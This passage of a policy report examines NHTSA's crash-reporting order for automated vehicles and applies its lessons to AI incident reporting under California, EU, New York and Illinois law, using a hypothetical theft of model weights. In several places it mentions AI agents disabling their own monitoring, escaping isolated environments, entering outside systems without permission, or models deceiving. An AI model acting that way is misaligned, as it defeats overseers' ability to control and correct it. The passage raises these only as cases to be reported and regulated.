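|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Only an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days, but towing counts only for automated driving systems |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Following month | Following month | Following month, with some minor crashes exempt |

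The original order also required companies to submit an update on the tenth day after learning of a serious crash (Hogan Lovells, *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS*, 2021). The 2023 amendment responded to industry concerns by giving companies five days to report less serious crashes, and it revised the definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). Under the current definition, a system also counts as engaged if someone tried to switch it on and failed.

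At the start of 2025, it was unclear whether the order would continue. One of President Trump's transition teams had recommended ending it, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. NHTSA kept the order but eased its rules that April. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, or report a crash that another company has already reported, unless they have different information. A monthly report is due if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle was alone in the crash or hit something, so a company doesn't have to report that another driver bumped its robotaxi at a red light and caused little damage.

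NHTSA said it dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. It added that most companies contacted officials directly after a particularly serious crash. These are good reasons for a longer deadline, although the last depends on companies continuing to make contact without being required to. Consumer Reports objected that the amendment did little about companies failing to report crashes at all.

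The current order expires in April 2028. NHTSA announced that it would propose a permanent regulation to replace it, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, and was still planning to do so in May 2026.

### How many crashes companies have reported

NHTSA's first summary covered crashes from July 2021 to mid-May 2022. More recent figures for automated driving systems come from *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which excludes duplicates and crashes outside the study's scope. The estimates in the last row are from NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

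| Period | Automated driving systems | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to mid-May 2022 | 130 crashes | 392 crashes |
| 2021 to 2024 | 828 crashes | – |
| January 2025 to August 2026 | 1,622 crashes | – |
| NHTSA's estimate for each coming year | 5,425 reports | 3,704 reports |

Reported crashes involving automated driving systems rose from about 20 a month in the first three and a half years to about 80 a month since, even though the 2025 amendment exempted some minor crashes from reporting. NHTSA says its estimate of Level 2 reports matches the number it now receives. Its estimate for automated driving systems assumes much more growth, because companies filed only 3,773 reports on them in the first five years.

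Tesla accounts for many of the Level 2 reports. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counted 950 Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed from January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Part of any increase may come from people using the systems more, but the crash reports don't measure usage.

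### What researchers learned from the reports

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published the most useful study in July 2026. Its researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and used a common-sense standard to judge which ones people would normally report to the police. Only 22% met that standard, according to Carrier Management (2026). Of these, 89 crashes involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies.

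The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. Waymo's vehicles had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 4.06 per million miles, as Smart Cities Dive reported, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

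This is fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers did in those cities. Waymo's own researchers had found a similar advantage in 2024, but IIHS is a more independent source because it does not sell robotaxis. The result is not evidence about other companies, or about Waymo in places with snow.

Jang instead compared the kinds of crashes that automated vehicles and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' crash descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of the automated vehicles' crashes, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share.

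In the more serious rear-end crashes, other drivers hit automated vehicles from behind about eight times as often as the automated vehicles hit the vehicle in front. The IIHS found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven ones. This is evidence against the idea that robotaxis, or at least Waymo's, cause such crashes by braking too abruptly.

A 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which Jang summarises, seems to conflict with Jang's result on turns. It matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. The automated and driver-assistance vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most situations, but about twice the odds when turning and five times the odds at dawn or dusk. Both results could be right, because the 2024 study combined Level 2 cars with driverless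 ones and compared the odds of a crash, whereas Jang compared the mix of crashes.

### Why a crash count cannot rank companies

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. Without such figures, researchers cannot calculate crash rates from the reports, as *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out.

| | Company A | Company B |
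|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 60 | 12 |
| Miles driven | 40 million | 3 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.5 | 4 |

Company A has five times as many crashes, but Company B's vehicles crash more than twice as often per mile, so a newspaper that had only the crash totals would probably criticise the wrong company.

Crash rates per mile are comparable only if they count the same kinds of crashes. Motorhead reports that Tesla's robotaxis had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles without a person on board to monitor them, or about 12 per million. That is about three times the IIHS figure for human drivers, but the human figure leaves out most minor crashes, which Tesla has to report. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to involve the police, as in the IIHS study, that would be about five crashes, or roughly 2.6 per million miles, which is below the human rate. That share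 may not hold for Tesla, and five crashes are too few to show whether its robotaxis have such crashes more or less often than human drivers.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mistake is common with deployed AI. Officials collect data to spot problems, and others then treat it as a fair test of which system is better. A valid comparison would need the same definition of a crash, a measure of exposure, similar driving conditions and equally complete reporting.

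NHTSA agrees that its data cannot support such comparisons. In 2026 it rejected requests to collect mileage, describing the order as an "early-warning mechanism" and saying it could ask for mileage during an investigation. That approach is reasonable for finding defects, but without mileage the public cannot tell whether most of these systems are getting safer. IIHS concluded that federal monitoring is inadequate for a large expansion of automated vehicles, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026). Each company could report its monthly mileage at little cost, because fleet operators already track it.

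### Gaps and distortions in the files

A carmaker can report only the crashes it knows about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that some cars send the manufacturer detailed data almost immediately, while others send little or nothing. The manufacturer of a less connected car may not learn of a crash unless the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. A company that monitors its cars well can therefore make them look more dangerous than those of a company that does not.

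Duplicate filings inflate the totals. Jang found that 437 of the 3,773 filings on automated driving systems were earlier versions of other filings. Jang then set aside 305 that were outside the study's scope and removed another 363 by merging reports of the same crash. Many of those 363 covered crashes reported by both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, or by both Waymo and its partner, Transdev.

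Companies also fill in the form differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who searched the 2021 to 2024 crashes for "None" would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Towing is also a misleading sign of damage, because fleet operators often collect a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. A truck towed only the automated vehicle in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle in 159.

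Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. The agency also removes personal details. One published Waymo report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, hides the day and street names but still explains how a car hit the robotaxi from behind at a red light. When a company withholds the whole description, outsiders may learn little more than that a crash happened. Hill and Parkinson wrote in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026) that three newly identified deaths raised questions about how much the public can learn from redacted records.

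The descriptions matter because they sometimes contradict the rest of the form. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote employee was driving a Tesla robotaxi. In two of them, Tesla had not entered a remote operator in the driver field and mentioned the remote driving only in the description.

But the company writes the description, and its wording can mislead. Jang's language model read companies' descriptions of 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, according to the recorded points of contact. The model identified only seven correctly, even though it had been told to rely on the geometry of the crash.

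### What Cruise left out

In the best-known breach of the order, Cruise left information out of its description of a crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

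Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day and sent the required update ten days after the crash. Both reports described the collision but left out the dragging, which Cruise staff already knew about. NHTSA needed that detail most, because a human driver had started the accident but Cruise's software had made the injuries worse.

Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million in a September 2024 settlement with NHTSA. That November, it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in return for a deferred prosecution. Both penalties were small compared with the billions of dollars General Motors had spent on Cruise.

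Other consequences were much more serious. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, accusing the company of misrepresenting the cars' safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 vehicles to change their software, and lost its chief executive. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. A company deciding what to report has more to fear from losing its permit than from the fine.

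The NHTSA settlement also required Cruise to report how many vehicles it had, how many miles they drove and whether anyone was at the wheel. NHTSA does not routinely collect such exposure data from any company.

### Investigations that began with reports, and one that did not

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or dust while the Full Self-Driving system was on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Together, the reports suggested that the system might not cope with poor visibility, though any one of them alone would have shown little. NHTSA says Level 2 reports have informed many other investigations.

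The reports can also reveal that a company files late. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had filed many reports several months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

Crash reports do not capture dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo reported no collisions, and it recalled its software in December 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo installed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In May, NHTSA had declined to require reports of near misses because they would add to companies' work. The school bus case is a reason to reconsider, at least for violations this clear.

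### From crashes to misbehaving models

The rule on notice seems the easiest to copy for general AI models. A similar rule could have required prompt reports on the Medicare breach and the disputed RubyGems incident.

Lawmakers could also follow the order in not requiring companies to judge what caused an incident. A carmaker reports that its system was on and that someone went to hospital. California's law, by contrast, requires a developer to judge whether a model's deception has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Requiring developers to report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission would avoid that judgement.

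NHTSA's experience suggests that three or four people can review thousands of crash reports a year. The agency estimates that three-quarters of the reports take about 15 minutes to review and the rest about two hours, or 6,582 hours a year for 9,574 reports. Reports on AI agents would probably take longer, because an official might have to read through days of an agent's actions to understand what went wrong. NHTSA's one-day deadline also suggests that states that want AI incident reports within 72 hours will benefit from the speed only if someone is ready to act on the reports.

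Other parts of the reporting system depend on crashes being physical events. A crash has a time and a place and usually leaves visible damage, but whether an AI model misbehaved may depend on what its operator meant by an instruction. Crashes also tend to have witnesses, and NHTSA checks companies' reports against police records, news stories and complaints. An AI agent that disables its monitoring inside a laboratory may leave no evidence outside the company.

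Exposure is also harder to measure for AI agents. Miles are an imperfect unit for vehicles, but agents have no obvious equivalent. An agent has far fewer chances to do harm in an hour of summarising documents than in an hour with access to a bank account. The incident counts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 cannot show whose models are safer, because the companies counted different things and may not have searched equally hard. Regulators could start by asking each developer how many hours its agents ran, what they had access to, and what share of the records it searched.

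## Complying with several regimes at once: cost, secrecy and legal risk

A developer large enough to be covered by California's law will usually also have to comply with the EU's AI Act and, from January 2027, with the laws of New York and Illinois. All four laws require incident reports, but an incident can become reportable under one law weeks before it does under another.

### A stolen model

Suppose that in 2027 thieves copy the weights of a large developer's frontier model. The developer discovers the theft 20 days later, on a Monday. On day 30, the police tell it that the thieves used the model to attack a factory's control system, and that the attack injured a worker. The developer is publicly traded, sells the model in the EU and has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

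*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the research group METR for laboratory staff, sets out the European and Californian deadlines. The table adds the rules of New York, Illinois and the federal government.

| Recipient | What starts the clock | Due by | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, on the theft | Discovery of the theft, day 20 | Day 25 | A company that had not signed the Code could argue that theft alone is not a serious incident |
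| AI Office, on the injury | News of the injury, day 30 | Day 45, if the harm is serious | Whether an update to the first report would be enough |
| California's Cal OES | Discovery that the theft led to an injury, day 30 | Day 45 | Officials might count from day 20, which would make it day 35 |
| Police or a safety agency, under California law | Discovery that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours later | Whether the thieves are about to hurt someone else |
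| New York and Illinois | Reasonable belief that the theft led to an injury, day 30 | Day 33 | An earlier suspicion might start the clock sooner |
| Investors, under federal securities rules | The company's decision that the theft matters to them | Four business days later, so day 27 if it decides on day 21 | The company makes this judgement itself |
| NIST, the NSA or CISA | No legal trigger | No fixed date | The White House wants disclosure "immediately" but has not defined the word |

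From day 20 to day 30, the AI Office would be the only AI regulator that the company had to tell. Cal OES might not hear until day 45, almost three weeks after the AI Office, even if the company is based in California. An early warning could have helped American officials protect the factory.

The kind of injury also matters, because California requires a report for any bodily injury that results from the theft, while the EU's category covers only serious harm to health. If the worker only broke a finger, the developer would probably have to report the injury to California but not to the AI Office, which would need only the existing report on the theft. If the thieves had also copied customers' personal data, data protection laws would require more notices.

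### Noticing that something has happened

No deadline covers the 20 days before the developer discovered the theft. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. Thieves could copy it over 20 days at about 4.6 megabits a second, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream. To spot such a slow transfer in a busy data centre, a developer needs records of every account and program that reads the weights, and of all the data that leaves the machines holding them. If it deletes those records after two weeks, it will have no evidence on day 20 of how the thieves got in.

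OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person among its protections for unreleased weights. According to the framework, the company may learn of incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Someone then has to judge whether an alert is serious. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

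In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said it had response leads and staff on call across several functions. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a named incident commander, a 24/7 duty roster, at least one live drill in the past year and designated contacts at government agencies. Both companies said they could roll back a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide, which helps when an update goes wrong but doesn't affect a stolen copy. The institute found no information on frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though OpenAI has since published an outline of its process.

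### What reporting costs

The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate of 83 hours per quarterly report gives a rough sense of the time required. If a developer sent each of the three states a summary of internal-use risks every three months, and each summary took that long, the 12 summaries would take about 1,000 hours a year, or half of one employee's time. Even if that estimate was too low, a developer can reuse most of the work because the three states ask for much the same summary.

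CISA estimated in 2024 that its planned rule on critical infrastructure would cost industry about $1.4 billion over 11 years. That is about $400 a year for each of more than 300,000 organisations. An AI developer would pay far more because it would file far more often, but the expense would still be small for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

Delay may burden developers more than paperwork does. Kodama and Chen note that the EU's Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days, or four weeks, with a model before release. That matters to a company that releases a new model every two or three months, although it can do other preparation in the meantime.

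Refusing to sign the Code may not save money either. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission says it expects a company that hasn't signed to explain how it complies, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's. The Commission also warns that such a company may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta could therefore end up doing more paperwork than the companies that signed.

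### One document for California and the EU

OpenAI (2026) published its framework on 28 May and presented it as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements. The document is the safety framework that SB 53 requires in California, but in the EU it is only the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office.

OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks, and sorts them into the Code's four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. California's law does not cover manipulation but does cover serious crimes that a model commits by itself, which OpenAI puts under loss of control.

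OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not exactly match either law. It mentions more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas California also counts serious injuries towards the 50. The definition says only that severe harm includes these cases, so it probably covers injuries too, but the wording is open to dispute.

Combining the documents may also make European commitments enforceable in California. OpenAI promises to update its Model Report on any model subject to the EU's AI Act if its case for the model's safety no longer holds. California has no such rule, but it does require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so its attorney general could argue that a missed European update breaks California law. This gives companies a reason to word a joint document cautiously. OpenAI, for example, writes that it "may solicit" advice from outside experts. New York's requirement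 to describe practices "in detail" may lead companies to be more specific.

For incidents, OpenAI uses a broad internal definition and then checks each case against the laws that might apply. This seems sensible, because an engineer who notices a problem should not have to know four legal definitions. But the legal check may come too late. OpenAI says it will take the information for a report from its investigation and repair work, and both could still be going on when New York's 72-hour reporting deadline passes.

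OpenAI also splits responsibility for compliance between two companies in its group, with OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU. If staff in San Francisco discovered a theft, the Irish company would have five days to report it. It could try to argue that the five days began only when its American sister company told it about the theft, but the AI Office would have little reason to accept that.

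### Redactions, trade secrets and hacked regulators

Each regime lets companies withhold some information from the public, but the rules differ. A developer may publish a redacted framework in California, send the full text to the AI Office, and show an auditor in Illinois the unredacted version on its own premises. It must track who has seen which version, because an unexplained difference could look like concealment.

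A company that calls something a trade secret may have to prove it. xAI sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to AI Law Wiki, Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general and hypothetical. A company would have a better chance if it named the information at risk and explained how a rival could use it.

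Confidential filing avoids this problem but creates a collection of sensitive information that someone could steal. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system in which chemical plants had filed security plans and assessments of their own weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers took any data, but it warned companies that theft was possible. A collection of reports on AI incidents would be at least as attractive to a hostile government.

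In the stolen-model case, the developer's report to the AI Office has to describe the chain of events. If the developer has not yet fixed the flaw that the thieves used, anyone who steals the report learns how to steal another model. Sending copies to state offices in Sacramento, Albany and Springfield would increase the risk, especially since some of these offices may share reports with other agencies.

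One way to limit the risk is to leave the technical details out of the first report and let officials read them at the company's office. Officials would then be slower to warn other developers with the same flaw, which seems acceptable for the few days it takes to fix it, but not for months.

The public will see much less. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Cal OES's annual report on incidents will leave out names, and so will the annual report on whistleblowing that the attorney general must produce from January 2027.

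### When a report becomes evidence

Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. These details could help other developers prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use them to show what the company knew and when.

The injured factory worker, for example, might sue the developer for negligence. The worker would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. The report to the AI Office would show that the developer knew by day 20 that criminals had its model, and might include which precaution it had neglected. California's exemption from public records requests does not by itself stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy of a report.

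A report can also show that a company broke its promises. OpenAI says in its framework that it runs models in isolated environments with outbound connections restricted by default. California law requires OpenAI to follow its framework, and a report explaining how an agent got out of such an environment would be evidence of whether it had.

A cautious company may therefore report as little as the law allows. It may also have outside lawyers run the investigation so it can claim legal privilege over the findings. Privilege would keep the findings from the injured worker, but also from engineers at other companies who could learn from them.

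### The case for and against a safe harbour

Kolt and colleagues proposed a safe harbour because fear of lawsuits makes developers reluctant to disclose. Often only the company knows about an incident, so regulators can't learn from it unless the company reports it.

The main objection is that the threat of liability gives companies one of their best reasons to prevent accidents. In its analysis of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the framework's other obligations.

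Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan effort by several senators to hold both the makers and the users of advanced AI liable for misuse under civil and criminal law.

A safe harbour can be much narrower. In American aviation, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Under the 2022 federal law on infrastructure incidents, nobody can use a company's report as evidence in court, but an injured person can still prove the same facts from the company's logs and emails.

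The 2022 law's approach seems better for AI incidents that hurt someone. The factory worker would lose access only to information that an ordinary lawsuit could still uncover, and writing a full report would not leave the developer worse off. The aviation approach suits near misses, where there is no victim to compensate.

### The task force's call in November 2026

After its warnings to developers in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has moved towards a safe harbour. According to Emergent, it advised federal agencies at a closed meeting in mid-November to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that voluntarily disclose critical security incidents. The limits would apply for the next 12 months but could last longer. Officials said the existing standards for taking action against companies might be outdated and might discourage them from sharing information.

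This was advice to federal regulators only, and each agency will decide how to follow it. In the stolen-model case, a federal agency might hold back, but the injured worker could still sue, California's attorney general could seek penalties and the AI Office could impose a fine. Federal restraint does not bind the states, and California sued OpenAI the same month.

The 12-month period is another weakness. Investigations and lawsuits often take years, so a company would want to know whether a report filed in 2027 would still be protected in 2029. An agency could settle this by promising in writing never to use a report from this period against the company that filed it. The agency would also have to specify which incidents count as critical and whether the promise covers a company whose own carelessness caused the harm.

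### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a company can also argue that a disclosure law is unconstitutional. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and courts apply this to companies. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three tests that courts use:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
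- **The Central Hudson test** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **The Zauderer test** is the easiest to pass. It allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information if this is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome.

Much therefore depends on whether a judge considers a report commercial and factual. The main recent rulings come from the Supreme Court and federal courts in California, including the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states.

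| Court and date | What the law required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, 2018 | Disclosures by crisis pregnancy centres about their services | Struck down |
| Ninth Circuit, 2019 | Warnings in phone shops about radiation from phones carried in pockets | Upheld |
| Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Reports by social media companies on how they handle hate speech, misinformation and similar topics | Blocked |
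| Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Reports by online services on the risks they pose to children | Blocked |
| District court, March 2026 | Public summaries of AI training data | Allowed for now |
| Ninth Circuit, November 2026 | Large companies' emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Allowed for now |
| Ninth Circuit, November 2026 | Indirect emissions, and reports on financial risks from climate change | Blocked |

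The March 2026 ruling came in xAI's case against AB 2013. Judge Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public decide whether to use one model or another, according to a passage reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The judge applied the Central Hudson test and refused to block the law, but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July, the Knight Institute, a free-speech group, filed a brief supporting the law and arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The First Amendment objection is therefore contested even among free-speech advocates.

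The climate ruling may matter more for risk reports, although it was not about AI. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) says that the court found the requirements for indirect emissions and climate-risk reports likely to violate the First Amendment. Business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce brought the case (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). The blocked climate-risk reports resemble SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk, since in both a company must assess something that may never happen.

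SB 53's other duties look safer. In the social media case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could make companies disclose policies they already had, which is close to making a developer publish its own safety framework. An incident report that gives a date and describes a theft contains facts that hardly anyone would call controversial. The report on deception is more open to challenge, because the developer must state that its model's behaviour has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

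Keeping reports confidential does not remove the legal risk. The reports on risks to children would also have been confidential, and the court still blocked the law. Confidentiality could even weaken the state's case. Bernal treated the training data summaries as commercial speech because they could help customers choose between products, and a report that customers cannot read does not do that. Still, agencies have collected crash reports and similar facts for decades, and stopping them would be a large step for a court.

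Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts rather than judgements, connect disclosures to a company's products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. For example, a law could ask how many times a company's agents entered outside systems without permission, rather than whether the company considers them dangerous. Such a law would be easier to defend in court, but regulators would lose some of the most useful information, because the developer's own view of the danger is often the best informed.

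### Shared forms and mutual recognition

Governments already agree on much of what a safety framework should contain. CSIS compared nine state, European and voluntary schemes and found four common elements: a written framework, some form of publication, a risk assessment, and measures to reduce the risks. The schemes differ in which companies, models and risks they cover and in how much harm counts as catastrophic. Even so, the common elements make a shared format easier to design for frameworks than for incident reports.

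The OECD offers two voluntary reporting formats. Its common framework for reporting AI incidents gives governments a shared set of questions, and the European Commission has said it wants its own incident form to align with that framework. Since February 2025, the OECD has also run a questionnaire in which developers describe how they follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023, and it publishes the answers. Neither format replaces a report that the law requires.

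One form should not serve every purpose. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing and incident response, and warns that confusing them produces systems too broad to act on. After the theft, other developers would need to know how the thieves got in, regulators would need to know the dates and the harm, and someone would need to phone the factory. According to the Future of Life Institute, the forum's members have already agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

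A shared form would save typing, but companies would still have to decide whether each law requires a report, which is harder. Mutual recognition, in which one regulator accepts a report made to another, would save more work. California's provision for accepting federal reports does not cover foreign ones, so a report to the AI Office does not meet California's requirement.

Full recognition would require the EU and the American states to agree on what an incident is and how to protect each other's secrets. As a simpler first step, they could require a developer to send them a copy of any incident report it files with another government about a model it offers in their territory. In the stolen-model case, California and New York would then learn of the theft on day 25, five days before the developer heard about the injury. Demand for such copies is likely to grow, since Singer, Ziosi and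 colleagues expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. Companies will object that hackers could steal each copy and plaintiffs could request it. A protection like the one in the 2022 infrastructure law would address the concern about plaintiffs, but only in American courts.
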